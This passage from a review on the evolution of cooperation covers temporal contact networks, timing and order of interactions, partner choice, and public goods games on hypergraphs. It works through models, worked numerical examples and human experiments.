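The two studies' results are consistent once we account for g. Cardillo and colleagues' players updated once per window, so g was 1, and small values of g also gave less cooperation than the static network in the later study. Cardillo and colleagues could make updates less frequent only by lengthening the window, which also joined the isolated groups into a larger network. Li, Zhou and colleagues kept the window fixed and let players update many times on each snapshot, which gave clusters of cooperators time to form before contacts changed.

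This explains the harm at small g, but not why a temporal network can do better than a static one at larger g. One likely reason is that people have fewer neighbours at any one time, which usually makes it easier for cooperation to spread. For example, someone with ten contacts over a week may meet only three of them on a given morning.

Whether a large g is realistic depends on the behaviour. Cardillo and colleagues suggest that stockbrokers might change strategy after a couple of interactions, while trust between business partners builds up over many. A large g is plausible if each snapshot represents a season or a school year. It is harder to defend for face-to-face contacts, because with a window of one hour and g = 100, every player would have to reconsider their strategy every 36 seconds.

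### Bursts of activity

People's contacts are bursty, meaning that periods of intense activity alternate with long gaps. To test whether this affects cooperation, Li, Zhou and colleagues randomly exchanged the times and partners of the recorded contacts, which removed the bursts but kept the total number of contacts the same. Cooperation increased in all four datasets for nearly all windows, values of g and levels of temptation, so the bursts had been reducing cooperation. Even with the bursts, temporal networks had more cooperation than static ones.

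Cardillo and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they shuffled the order of the snapshots but kept each one intact. With the MIT data, cooperation then came close to the static level when updates were a week apart, whereas the original order had required updates two months apart.

Shuffling changes the bursts, but it also links more people together within a window of the same length. This happens because people in the original data often meet the same few contacts in consecutive scans, while consecutive scans in the shuffled data contain different contacts. *Randomized reference models for temporal networks* (2018), a review of such tests, describes this change in structure as dramatic. Bursts may therefore reduce cooperation mainly because they leave people in small groups for long periods.

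To compare datasets, Li, Zhou and colleagues defined a measure of how much the links change from one snapshot to the next, which they call temporality. For M snapshots, it is

temporality = 1/(M − 1) × Σ_m [Σ_ij |a_ij(m) − a_ij(m + 1)| / Σ_ij max{a_ij(m), a_ij(m + 1)}],

where a_ij(m) is 1 if i and j have a link in snapshot m and 0 otherwise. The fraction in square brackets is the number of links that appear in only one of two successive snapshots, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose one snapshot has ten links, the next has eight, and six are in both. Four links disappear and two are new, out of twelve in total, so the fraction is 6/12 = 0.5. Temporality is 0 if the links never change and 1 if every snapshot replaces all of them.

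With one-hour windows, the real data had high temporality, and shuffling the data lowered temporality and increased cooperation. Cooperation was also lower when temporality was very low, so Li, Zhou and colleagues concluded that an intermediate level is best. Their measure does not include g, so it cannot alone predict whether a temporal network will help cooperation.

### A threshold for the spread of defection

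Li, Zhou and colleagues also looked for a mathematical reason why intermediate windows work best, using a simpler model in which defection spreads like a disease. In each snapshot, player i is active with probability a_i, and an active player forms links with l others chosen at random. Inactive players have links only if active players choose them. A cooperator who meets a defector becomes a defector with probability λ, and a defector becomes a cooperator again with probability μ.

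Let D be the number of defectors and Q the sum of their activities. While defectors are rare,

dD/dt = −μD + λl[E(a)D + Q]

dQ/dt = −μQ + λl[E(a²)D + E(a)Q],

where E(a) is the average activity and E(a²) the average of its square. In the first equation, the term with E(a)D counts active cooperators who happen to link to a defector, and the term with Q counts cooperators to whom active defectors link. A few defectors will multiply if

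λl[E(a) + √E(a²)] > μ.

The average player has k = 2lE(a) links, so the same condition is λk/μ > D*, with

D* = 2E(a) / [E(a) + √E(a²)].

A higher D* makes it harder for defectors to spread. It is at most 1, which it reaches when everyone is equally active.

Suppose that 90% of players have an activity of 0.1 and 10% have an activity of 0.9. Then E(a) = 0.18, E(a²) = 0.09 and D* = 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. If active players form five links each and μ is 0.1, a few defectors will multiply once λ is above about 4.2%. If everyone had an activity of 0.18, the average number of links would be the same, but λ would have to be above about 5.6%. Unequal activity helps defection spread because very active players meet defectors more often and pass defection on to more players.

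The formula is an approximation that leaves out products of small quantities, so it is valid only when almost everyone cooperates. It also assumes that λ and μ are fixed, although they depend on payoffs in the simulations. Finally, it assumes that links are redrawn at random in every snapshot, so clusters of cooperators cannot form.

To apply the formula to the contact data, Li, Zhou and colleagues divided each player's degree in a snapshot by that player's degree in the static network. They averaged this ratio over all players in each snapshot, then calculated E(a) and E(a²) across snapshots. This measures how much activity varies over time, not between people. For example, if average activity is 0.4 in half the snapshots and 0 in the other half, D* is 0.83.

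In each dataset, D* was highest at an intermediate window, which fits the simulations. But for a single static network, this estimate sets everyone's activity to 1 and D* to 1, its maximum. It therefore cannot explain why a temporal network has more cooperation than a static one, and the simulations are better evidence for that.

### How quickly a strategy takes over

These studies started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and measured the resulting share of cooperators. On static networks, hubs tend to increase that share but make it harder for a lone cooperator to take over. In *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked whether hubs still make this takeover harder when contacts change.

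Li, Meng and colleagues compared scale-free networks with regular ones, using 200 players and an average degree of six. Each temporal network had 100 snapshots, and each snapshot contained a random fraction p of the links. Players played the donation game with accumulated payoffs and a selection strength of 0.01. After every round, one random player could copy a neighbour or keep their own strategy, so g = 10,000 rounds means about 50 updates per player. They estimated each fixation probability from 400,000 runs.

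On the static networks, the critical ratio (b/c)* was higher for the scale-free network than for the regular one, as earlier work had found. With p = 0.3, when people had 1.8 links at a time on average, the temporal scale-free network had the lower critical ratio at every g tested. With p = 0.7, or 4.2 links on average, the regular network again had the lower ratio. The crossover moved to lower values of p as g increased. *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation* (2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports that the sparse temporal scale-free networks had a lower critical ratio than the static scale-free network.

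Li, Meng and colleagues attribute the reversal to fixation time, the average time cooperation takes to spread from one player to the whole network when it succeeds. In a network of N players, this is roughly Nτ/2 updates, where τ is the average number of steps before two random walkers meet. Hubs lower τ because many people copy the same hub, so their lines of descent meet there.

A star is the extreme case. Under death-birth updating, walkers starting from two leaves of a large star meet after four steps on average, regardless of the number of leaves, so fixation with 100 leaves takes about 200 updates. On a regular network of the same size, walkers take at least about 100 steps to meet, and fixation takes at least about 5,000 updates.

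Speed matters when a snapshot lasts for only g updates. Let ρ be the fixation probability on a snapshot that never changes. In Li, Meng and colleagues' approximation, the chance that a lone cooperator takes over within g updates is

ρ × (1 − e^(−2g/(Nτ))).

The table applies this formula to two imaginary networks of 200 players. A lone cooperator is more likely to eventually take over on the slow network, but it takes over sooner on the fast one.

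| Updates per snapshot (g) | Fast network (ρ = 0.48%, τ = 200) | Slow network (ρ = 0.52%, τ = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.12% |
| 50,000 | 0.44% | 0.37% |
| 200,000 | 0.48% | 0.52% |

Most lone cooperators die out early on either network, so the difference in speed mainly affects those that succeed. If contacts change before cooperators have taken over, the cooperators lose some of the neighbours who were helping them. Sparse scale-free snapshots resemble the fast network, because cooperators take over much faster on them than on regular snapshots and have only a slightly lower fixation probability. In denser snapshots, the difference in speed shrinks and the difference in fixation probability grows, so the regular network does better.

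The calculation assumes that cooperators are randomly scattered at the start of each snapshot and covers only the largest connected part of the network, but its predictions agreed with the simulations. The pattern also held when Li, Meng and colleagues rewired some of the links instead of redrawing them all, and when the network changed at least as fast as strategies did.

They then compared contact records from a conference, a hospital ward, a high school and an office with snapshots they built to have the same number of links but nearly equal degrees. Cooperation was more likely to take over on the real networks with time windows of 30 minutes or two hours, depending on the dataset, but on the networks with nearly equal degrees with windows of six or twelve hours. Hubs therefore help by both measures when snapshots are sparse, but the two measures still conflict for dense and static networks.

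Tian, Meng and colleagues (2024) found in *Promoting collective intelligence* that the temporal networks most favourable to cooperation were those whose snapshots were single stars without clusters. This is surprising because a star that never changes cannot favour cooperation under death-birth updating, and clusters help cooperation on many static networks. A plausible explanation is that cooperators can take over a star quickly, then spread beyond that group if a new star forms among different people.

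Successive networks usually need to have something in common for cooperation to spread. When Li, Meng and colleagues alternated between snapshots of a scale-free network and snapshots of a regular one, cooperation was less likely to take over than when all snapshots came from either network alone. Clusters that formed on one network were of little use on the other. However, *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) found that random switching between networks with separate communities could favour cooperation even if each network alone would disfavour it.

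A temporal network can raise the fixation probability of cooperators without favouring them over defectors. *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks* reports that sequences of growing networks had higher fixation probabilities than static ones, even under neutral drift, so a lone defector would benefit just as much. To show that selection favours cooperation, researchers have to compare cooperators with defectors on the same sequence.

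### The order in which people interact

Two temporal networks can contain the same snapshots in a different order. *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions* (Meng, McAvoy and Li, 2025) derives the exact critical ratio for any sequence of snapshots under weak selection and death-birth updating. In its model, people play only with their current contacts and average their payoffs, but they can copy anyone they meet at any point in the record, so the copying network is static even though the game network changes.

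As on a static network, selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more on average than the people two steps away on the copying network, who are its competitors. Meng and colleagues trace copying backwards using coalescing random walks, but they also have to keep track of who is playing at each moment. Let u_t(i, j) be the probability that the lines of descent of i and j have not met after t updates. Then

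(b/c)* = Σ_t X(t) / Σ_t [Y_2(t) − Y_0(t)].

X(t) is the average of u_t between a player and a competitor two copying steps away, counting only competitors who have someone to play with at time t. Y_2(t) is the average of u_t between the player and that competitor's game partner, and Y_0(t) is the average between the player and its own game partner. The denominator measures how much more a cooperator's own partners resemble it than its competitors' partners do. If every link is always active, the sums become average meeting times and the formula reduces to the static one, t_2/(t_3 − t_1).

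Early snapshots count for more in these sums because u_t falls as t increases. By the time later snapshots arrive, the newcomer's strategy has often taken over or died out, so the game can no longer affect the result. If two random walkers take 100 steps on average to meet, and each snapshot lasts long enough for everyone to update once on average, the weight halves after about 35 snapshots.

To find out which snapshots should come first, Meng and colleagues derived an approximation. For a game network that does not change, it is roughly

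(b/c)* ≈ τH / (1 + τ − 2H), with H = q/ℓ.

Here τ is the average meeting time on the copying network, and q is the combined degree of everyone who is playing, as a share of that network's total degree. The quantity ℓ is the chance that a step from a player to a neighbour on one of the two networks, followed by a step on the other, leads back to the same player. When ℓ is high, the person who receives help is likely to copy the helper, who then receives help in return.

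Meng and colleagues call H the priority of hubs. If a snapshot contains a single link, H is the harmonic mean of the two players' degrees on the copying network. The following values use τ = 100.

| Who is playing | H | Approximate critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with 3 neighbours each | 3 | 3.2 |
| A hub with 20 neighbours and a person with 3 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Two hubs with 20 neighbours each | 20 | 33 |

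A person with three neighbours copies each of them a third of the time, so they often return the help they receive, whereas a hub with 20 neighbours copies each only one time in 20 and returns help less often. Snapshots with low H should therefore come early, and hubs should interact mostly in later ones.

The Barabási–Albert model has the opposite order if each new node plays when it joins, because the oldest nodes become the hubs. In a 20-player example from a 2024 preprint of the study by Meng and colleagues, the critical ratio was almost 20 in this order. It dropped sharply when they reversed the order, and random orders gave values in between.

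Meng and colleagues also rearranged contacts recorded in an office, a high school, an exhibition and a hospital. In the original data, hubs were active at irregular times, and the critical ratio was within the range that random orders produced. Sorting the snapshots from low to high H gave a lower critical ratio than either the original order or 100 random ones. For the hospital data, sorting turned a negative ratio, at which selection cannot favour cooperation, into a positive one. Some dense scale-free networks had a negative ratio when static, but all of those tested had a positive one when the researchers treated each link as a separate snapshot and sorted the links by H.

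Meng and colleagues proved that if everyone has the same degree on the copying network, the critical ratio approaches that degree in large populations, whatever the order of the games. This holds even when interactions come in bursts, although bursts reduced cooperation in Li, Zhou and colleagues' simulations. The models differ in several ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that bursts in those simulations interrupted copying as well as play, whereas people in Meng and colleagues' model can always copy all their contacts.

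Meng and colleagues suggest that offices could apply the rule when they schedule meetings between teams, and hospitals when they schedule consultations. Their calculations are not enough to support this, because "early" in the model means soon after a single cooperator appears in a population of defectors. If cooperators can appear at any time, no fixed schedule will put the hubs' contacts late for all of them.

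### When only the information changes

People may deal regularly with the same partners but get news of only some of them on any given day. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (Zhao, Zhou and Li, 2026) models this by keeping the game network fixed and changing only the copying network. Players earn payoffs from all their neighbours, but when they update their strategies, they can observe and copy only those they are linked to in the current snapshot.

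Zhao and colleagues built the snapshots from contacts in an office, a high school and a village. In all three, the critical ratio was lower than with static information, and it fell further as the windows became shorter. Switching snapshots quickly can raise the critical ratio, or prevent selection from favouring cooperation at all, when both networks change. But when only the information changed, the ratio stayed about the same or fell, even at g = 10. A likely reason is that cooperators keep receiving help from their neighbours while the information changes.

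The drop in the number of neighbours people observe does not explain why sparse snapshots help cooperation. On a small lattice where everyone plays with eight neighbours, Zhao and colleagues found the same critical ratio, 20.44, whether everyone could observe all eight neighbours, only six or only four. The ratio fell when some people could observe more neighbours than others, even though the average number stayed the same.

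They measure this inequality by ξ, the average of the squared number of observable neighbours divided by the square of the average. If everyone plays with d neighbours and the observation links are otherwise random, the probability ℓ from Meng and colleagues' analysis becomes

ℓ ≈ (1 + ξ) / (2d).

In a large population where everyone plays, the critical ratio is close to 1/ℓ. If all players have equal information, ξ = 1 and the ratio is d. Suppose everyone plays with eight neighbours, but half the players can observe two of them and half can observe six. The average number observed is 4 and the average of its square is 20, so ξ = 20/16 = 1.25. The critical ratio then falls from 8 to about 7.1.

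Someone who can observe only two neighbours copies each of them half the time. If one is a well-informed cooperator whom many people can observe, the poorly informed player often copies that cooperator and returns the help. The cooperator can spread cooperation to several people this way, and each of them adds to the cooperator's payoff. Unequal information therefore makes help more likely to come back to the person who gave it.

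Inequality in the copying network usually raises the critical ratio when people also play on that network, because hubs then have many game partners as well as many people to copy. Zhao and colleagues got the lowest critical ratios when people with many game partners had the fewest observation links. Observation links in their model work in both directions, so a hub that observes few people can also be copied by only a few. This may explain why Wang found, in contrast, that hubs should consult more neighbours. In Wang's model, a hub can consult few people and still be visible to all its neighbours.

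Very unequal snapshots have the disadvantage that they often split into disconnected parts. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, cooperators on a single static snapshot of this kind spread through the largest part and then stopped. When the snapshots changed, new links let cooperators reach more of the population in steps until everyone cooperated. The order of the snapshots mattered here too, and putting those with the highest ℓ first gave the lowest critical ratio, in some cases nearly half the value with static information.

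### Experiments with changing and limited contact

The experiments that shuffled neighbours after every round provide some evidence about people. They correspond to g = 1, where the simulations predict less cooperation than on a static network. Rand and colleagues observed this when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. But these experiments cannot show whether cooperation would recover if people kept the same neighbours for ten or twenty rounds at a time. Li, Zhou and colleagues called for experiments that include changing contacts and bursts.

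In *Limitation of time promotes cooperation in structured collaboration systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) modelled pairs who play a game over the time they spend together. Cooperation increased when everyone's total collaboration time had the same limit, and experiments with more than 1,400 people confirmed this. Under an equal limit, someone with many contacts has to divide the same number of hours among more partners, so they cannot collect payoffs for longer than anyone else. The result supports limiting everyone's time equally, but the study did not directly test bursts, the order of interactions or how quickly contacts should change.

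## Networks in which people choose their partners

In the models of changing contacts above, links formed and broke regardless of how people behaved. But people also leave partners who let them down and look for better ones. On a fixed network, a defector keeps benefiting from a cooperating neighbour until that neighbour stops cooperating. If the neighbour can leave instead, the defector may earn more per game than a cooperator but less overall, because it has fewer cooperators to play with.

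### How choosing partners changes the game

In 2006, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, calculated when the loss of partners outweighs the gain from defecting. In their model, any two people can form a link. Let i and j each stand for cooperator (C) or defector (D). Two unlinked people of types i and j form a link at a rate α_iα_j, where α measures how eagerly each type seeks partners, and an existing link between them breaks at a rate γ_ij. If N_ij is the number of possible links between the two types and X_ij is the number that exist, then

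dX_ij/dt = α_iα_j(N_ij − X_ij) − γ_ij X_ij.

The number of links settles when new links replace broken ones. At that point, the share of possible links that exist is

φ_ij = α_iα_j / (α_iα_j + γ_ij).

Now suppose that links turn over so quickly that they reach this balance before anyone changes strategy. Each pair then plays for a fraction φ_ij of the time, so its average payoffs are the usual ones multiplied by φ_ij. Since everyone plays with everyone else part of the time, the population behaves like a well-mixed one that plays a different game. In the donation game with a share x of cooperators, the average payoffs per possible partner are

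f_C = x(b − c)φ_CC − (1 − x)cφ_CD and f_D = xbφ_CD.

If almost everyone cooperates, cooperators earn more than defectors when (b − c)φ_CC > bφ_CD. This is the same as

b/c > 1/r, with r = (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC.

The condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, but here r measures how selective people are. It is 0 if cooperators are linked to defectors as much of the time as to each other, and 1 if they are never linked to defectors. A lone cooperator still earns less than the defectors around it, so both full cooperation and full defection are stable. The tipping point between them, where f_C = f_D, is

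x* = c(1 − r) / [(b − c)r].

Pacheco and colleagues give an example with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Everyone has α = 0.4, so unlinked pairs form links at a rate of 0.16. Links break at a rate of 0.1 between two cooperators, 0.8 between a cooperator and a defector, and 0.32 between two defectors.

| Player's choice and partner's choice | Payoff while linked | Share of time linked | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
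| Cooperate with a cooperator (R) | 0.5 | 61.5% | 0.308 |
| Cooperate with a defector (S) | −0.5 | 16.7% | −0.083 |
| Defect on a cooperator (T) | 1 | 16.7% | 0.167 |
| Defect on a defector (P) | 0 | 33.3% | 0 |

The average payoffs have the order R > T > P > S, as in the stag hunt, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, with r = 0.73 and a tipping point of 37% cooperators. In a population of 100 that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, with a selection strength of β = 0.1, cooperators are almost certain to take over if links change fast but have practically no chance if everyone is permanently linked.

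Cooperation is still hard to start. Under the one-third rule, weak selection at these link rates favours a lone cooperator only if b/c is above about 2.1, and the ratio in the example is 2.

People also have to avoid quickly re-forming links with defectors. If links between cooperators last p times as long as links between a cooperator and a defector, then r = (p − 1)/(p + θ), where θ is the rate of link formation multiplied by the average lifetime of a link between cooperators. In the example, p = 8 and θ = 1.6. If everyone formed links ten times as fast, r would fall to 0.29 and b/c would have to exceed 3.4, because most broken links would soon form again.

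In the snowdrift game with b = 1 and c = 0.8, a well-mixed population settles at one third cooperators. With the link rates above, cooperators earn more than defectors whatever the proportion of each, so they take over completely.

These results assume that links change much faster than strategies. In simulations of 100 players, Pacheco and colleagues found that the predictions held more widely than this assumption suggests. There is one prediction for very fast links and another for very slow links, and the outcome clearly differed from both only within a roughly tenfold range of relative speeds. However, the model also assumes that people leave defectors sooner than cooperators and that anyone can find anyone else.

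### A critical speed, and hubs that nobody planned

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, dropped both the separation of speeds and the unlimited choice of partners. Their 1,000 players start with the same number of links, and half of them cooperate at first. All players want to keep links to cooperators and replace links to defectors. When a cooperator A is linked to a defector B, A may redirect the link to a random neighbour of B. The probability is given by the pairwise comparison formula and rises with A's payoff relative to B's. With β = 0.005, a cooperator who earns 20 less than the defector still redirects the link 47.5% of the time. Otherwise the link stays. If both are defectors, one of them redirects the link, more probably the one with the higher payoff. The new partner is chosen from B's neighbours because people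 tend to meet friends of friends. Such a partner may also be a good choice, since B has been looking for cooperators too.

Santos and colleagues varied W, the number of link updates for each strategy update. The hardest case they tested was a donation game with b/c = 2 and an average of 30 links per player. On a fixed network, the rule b/c > k would require a ratio above 30. Cooperators died out when W was small, but above a critical value of about 4 they eliminated the defectors. Rewiring at W = 4 is slow enough that only about a quarter of the network's 15,000 links come up for review in the time it takes each player to reconsider their strategy once on average.

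The critical W increased with the average number of links, since people had more bad links to replace. It also increased with the strength of selection, because strong selection eliminates cooperators before they can find each other.

Although everyone began with the same number of links, hubs emerged once players could redirect them. The largest hubs formed when W was close to its critical value, because few cooperators survived the early stages and dissatisfied players kept redirecting links towards them. Payoffs accumulate in this model, so these well-connected cooperators could then spread cooperation, as hubs do in simulations on scale-free networks. At higher W, more cooperators survived to receive links, so links were distributed more evenly.

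*The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* models the evolution of both cooperation and the readiness to change partners. Defectors became faster at switching than cooperators, who tended to form long relationships when there was no risk of exploitation. The defectors' constant search for new partners made the network more unequal, which helped cooperators survive, but the search also kept cooperators from wiping out defectors.

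### Network changes that nobody chooses

Partner choice helps cooperators by giving them better partners than defectors have. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* removes this advantage by letting the whole network switch at random, regardless of what people do. It gives an exact condition for weak selection to favour cooperation under death-birth updating, for almost any set of networks and switching probabilities. As on a fixed network, the condition compares a cooperator's payoff with that of a competitor two steps away. The comparison is averaged over all the networks, with each vacancy weighted by the chance that its new occupant's strategy will eventually take over, given the next network.

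In the main example, half the population forms a star and the other half is fully connected, with one link between the halves. At each switch, the star becomes the fully connected half and vice versa. If each person updates t times on average between switches, the critical ratio in a large population is

(b/c)* = (t³ + 10t² + 26t + 19) / (t² + 4t + 3).

This is 7 at t = 1 and about 16 at t = 10. If the network never switches, selection cannot favour cooperation in populations of 17 or more. Cooperators spread through the star faster than they disappear from the dense half, and each switch lets them do the same in the other half. In a larger example with 1,200 people and several communities of each kind, switching lowered the critical ratio from 188.1 to 3.49.

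Random switching between two networks that had no communities made cooperation harder, because it broke up clusters of cooperators. People who choose their partners can keep their links to cooperators when they leave defectors, so they do not need communities that take turns being dense and sparse.

### Experiments with partner choice

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, compared different speeds of rewiring. Nearly 800 volunteers (Harvard Gazette, 2011) played online in groups of about 20, starting with 20% of all possible links, or about four neighbours each. Cooperators gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 100. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average.

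After every round, 10% of all pairs came up for review in one condition and 30% in another. One member of each reviewed pair saw the other's last choice and could then break their link, or form one if they had none. Cooperation stayed high when 30% of pairs were reviewed, but fell when 10% were reviewed and when the network was fixed or shuffled. People mostly broke links with defectors and formed links with cooperators.

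*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* suggests that defectors in the fast condition may have switched to cooperation to attract new partners, even when their current neighbours were defecting. Over all rounds, however, these defectors were more likely to switch when more of their neighbours cooperated.

Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behavior and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, had 200 students play in groups of ten for 30 rounds. Each student had three partners and chose separately whether to cooperate with each one. Two cooperators earned €0.25 each, and two defectors earned nothing. If only one partner defected, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator lost €0.10. In half the groups, either partner could end a relationship after each round, and each then got a new partner at random from those who needed one.

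Fehl (2011) reports in *Experimental and theoretical investigations of the emergence and sustenance of prosocial behavior* that cooperation averaged 48% in fixed groups and was significantly higher where students could leave their partners. Students broke 51% of links after the first round but only 11% after the last. They mostly left defectors, although they could have stayed and retaliated. Cooperators also ended up in clusters where their partners were also linked to each other, even though nobody could see the overall network.

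The difference appeared in the first round, when 60% of choices were cooperative in the groups with partner choice and 48% in the fixed groups. No one had changed partners yet, so the prospect of losing or gaining partners must have mattered by itself. The models above don't include this effect, because their players copy others without looking ahead.

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let people choose whom to approach. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and each player started with five partners. Players could see everyone's choices over the previous five rounds. Anyone could end a link, but a new one needed both players' consent. Two cooperators earned 4 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. When one player defected on a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers varied how many links each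 player could change and how often.

| Experiment | Opportunities to change partners | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues | None, or 10% of pairs per round | Fell |
| Rand and colleagues | 30% of pairs per round | Stayed high |
| Fehl and colleagues | None | 48% on average |
| Fehl and colleagues | All three partners, every round | Significantly higher than 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Fell |
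| Wang and colleagues | From one change every three rounds to five per round | 80–100% until near the end |

Wang and colleagues found that the first few opportunities to change partners made the largest difference to cooperation and further ones added less, with no threshold. In the 10% condition of the 2011 experiment, cooperation fell even though each person made about one decision about a link per round. In Wang and colleagues' later experiment, one decision every three rounds was enough to sustain cooperation, probably because players could pick a particular cooperator and refuse a defector, while in 2011 the computer picked the pairs.

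Experience may also have raised the cooperation rates. Each of the 94 sessions had 24 players drawn from a pool of only 108 people, so each person played about 21 sessions on average. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and adjusted for experience, but newcomers might cooperate less. Cooperation also collapsed as the known final round approached, as one would expect if people cooperated partly to keep their partners.

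### When people keep defectors

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, only 10% of link changes were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40% of proposals from defectors. This was because a cooperator gained 4 points per round from adding a cooperating partner and lost only 1 from keeping a defector. When players could make three or five changes per round, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round. A few defections could then spread through the whole group, because cooperators responded by defecting instead of cutting their links to the defectors.

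The researchers then changed two payoffs, so that a cooperator lost 5 points to a defector and two defectors lost 1 point each. Cooperation increased and lasted longer, even though defectors now did more harm. Deletions rose to 22% of link changes, and in seven of the nine sessions with partner choice, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. The formula that Rand and colleagues used to compare games on fixed networks gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.2 for the old payoffs and 2.4 for the new ones, so the two games are almost the same by that measure. But when people can choose their partners, it also matters whether a link to a defector is worse than no link.

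Leaving is less useful if good partners are hard to find. In these experiments, people gave up nothing to get a new partner except the chance to make some other change. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) had people move around a grid with empty sites instead of picking partners directly. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as those at the edges stopped tolerating defectors.

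People may not need to know a stranger's history, since they can learn from their own dealings with a partner and leave a bad one. Bownds (2018) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which changing networks produced very high cooperation even without information about reputations. The experiment also found realistic conditions in which fixed networks did equally well. The experiments in *Know Thy Neighbor* found that information can even do harm if people have to pay for it.

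Changing partners very quickly can reduce cooperation. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* reports that cooperation among 1,529 people in 90 networks was highest when links changed at intermediate speeds. When links changed slowly, people kept many partners, including defectors. When links changed very fast, defectors reconnected to cooperators faster than cooperators could drop them, and people retaliated by defecting. Wang and colleagues saw no such decline, perhaps because their players could refuse new links.

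### Leaving groups that pay badly

People also choose which teams, clubs and joint projects to belong to. *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a public goods game on a hypergraph, in which people can belong to several groups. The simulation started with 1,000 people and 300 random groups of three. A person's current payoff, times a sensitivity *a* and divided by the cost of contributing, sets the number of groups they can belong to, with a minimum of one. If contributing costs 1 and *a* = 0.5, someone who earns 8 can belong to four groups.

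People who exceed their limit tend to leave the groups where their payoffs are lowest, and those below it tend to join the groups where payoffs are highest. If a group has no contributors for 1,000 time steps, a new group replaces it, with members drawn mainly from people with high payoffs. People also copy members of their groups by pairwise comparison.

When a was 0.5 and the multiplier on contributions was 4, cooperators gathered in groups that left many defectors isolated. The average person belonged to more than 30 groups, so groups had over 100 members on average. A contributor to a group of that size gets back only about 4% of their contribution, yet cooperation lasted because defectors could hardly join these groups. Raising the multiplier to 5 or 6 made cooperators die out. They earned more at first, but everyone then joined new groups so quickly that defectors mixed with the cooperators.

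At a = 0.8, cooperation went up and down repeatedly:

1. Contributions raise incomes, and people join more groups.
2. Cooperators meet more defectors, and fewer people contribute.
3. Incomes fall, and people leave groups.
4. Cooperators survive in small, separate clusters, earn more and start to expand again.

The cycle can end at the low point if the last cooperators disappear by chance. Yao and colleagues conclude that cooperation lasts only if people join new groups at a moderate rate.

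Many people can remain cooperators without helping each other much. With a = 0.5 and a multiplier of 3, about 40% of people remained cooperators, but mainly because the groups had broken up and defectors could no longer reach the cooperators. The starting conditions are also mild, because in a group of three with a multiplier of 3 or more, contributors get back at least what they put in. Contributing has a net cost only once groups grow. Anyone with enough income can join any group, whether or not they contribute. If members could turn defectors away, as players could in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, rapid expansion might do less damage.

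## Games played in groups

Yao and colleagues simulated people moving between groups, but most research on group games keeps membership fixed, which makes the effects of playing in groups easier to see. Groups determine who meets whom, and they can also change the payoffs, since several people's contributions may be worth more together than separately. People may also copy group members differently than they copy individual contacts.

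### Why a group is not a set of pairs

Suppose A, B and C run a shop together, and C and D share a car. A hypergraph represents this with two hyperedges, {A, B, C} and {C, D}. Its pairwise projection is an ordinary network with a link between any two people who share a group: A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D. The projection loses information, because three separate two-person partnerships among A, B and C would produce the same links.

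The loss affects payoffs. Modellers usually set up a public goods game on an ordinary network by forming one group for each person, made up of that person and their neighbours, as Santos and colleagues did in 2008. In this example, that turns two real groups into four. The table shows what happens if everyone except D contributes 1 to each of their groups and the multiplier r is 1.5.

| | Hypergraph | Pairwise projection |
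|---|---|---|
| Structure | {A, B, C} and {C, D} | Links A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D |
| Groups that play | {A, B, C} and {C, D} | {A, B, C} twice, {A, B, C, D} and {C, D} |
| Games that D plays | 1 | 2 |
| D's total payoff | 0.75 | 1.875 |

In the projection, D benefits from A's and B's contributions to a group of four that does not exist. Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* that there is no unique way to define a group in an ordinary network.

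Some payoffs also cannot be split into pairs, even when the membership is right. Suppose moving C's wardrobe takes two people and is worth 1 to C. Help from A alone or B alone is worth nothing, so the two pairwise payoffs add up to 0, but C gets 1 if both help. The standard public goods game, by contrast, is linear: every contribution adds the same amount to the pot, so the payoffs can be split into what each member gives every other member.

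### Public goods games on random hypergraphs

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated the linear public goods game with 1,000 players in random groups. In each simulation, all groups had the same size n, between two and five. At each step, the program picks a random player and one of that player's groups. Every member of this group plays a game in each group they belong to, and a cooperator contributes 1 to every game. The members then average their payoffs over their games. The chosen player looks at the best-paid member of the group and copies that member's strategy with probability

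(π_best − π_own) / Δ,

where Δ is the largest possible gap between the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector.

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors receive the same amount on average from other people's contributions. A cooperator also pays 1 into each game and gets r/n of it back, so the payoff gap is 1 − r/n, whatever the others do. The share of cooperators x then follows the replicator equation

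dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r/n − 1)/Δ.

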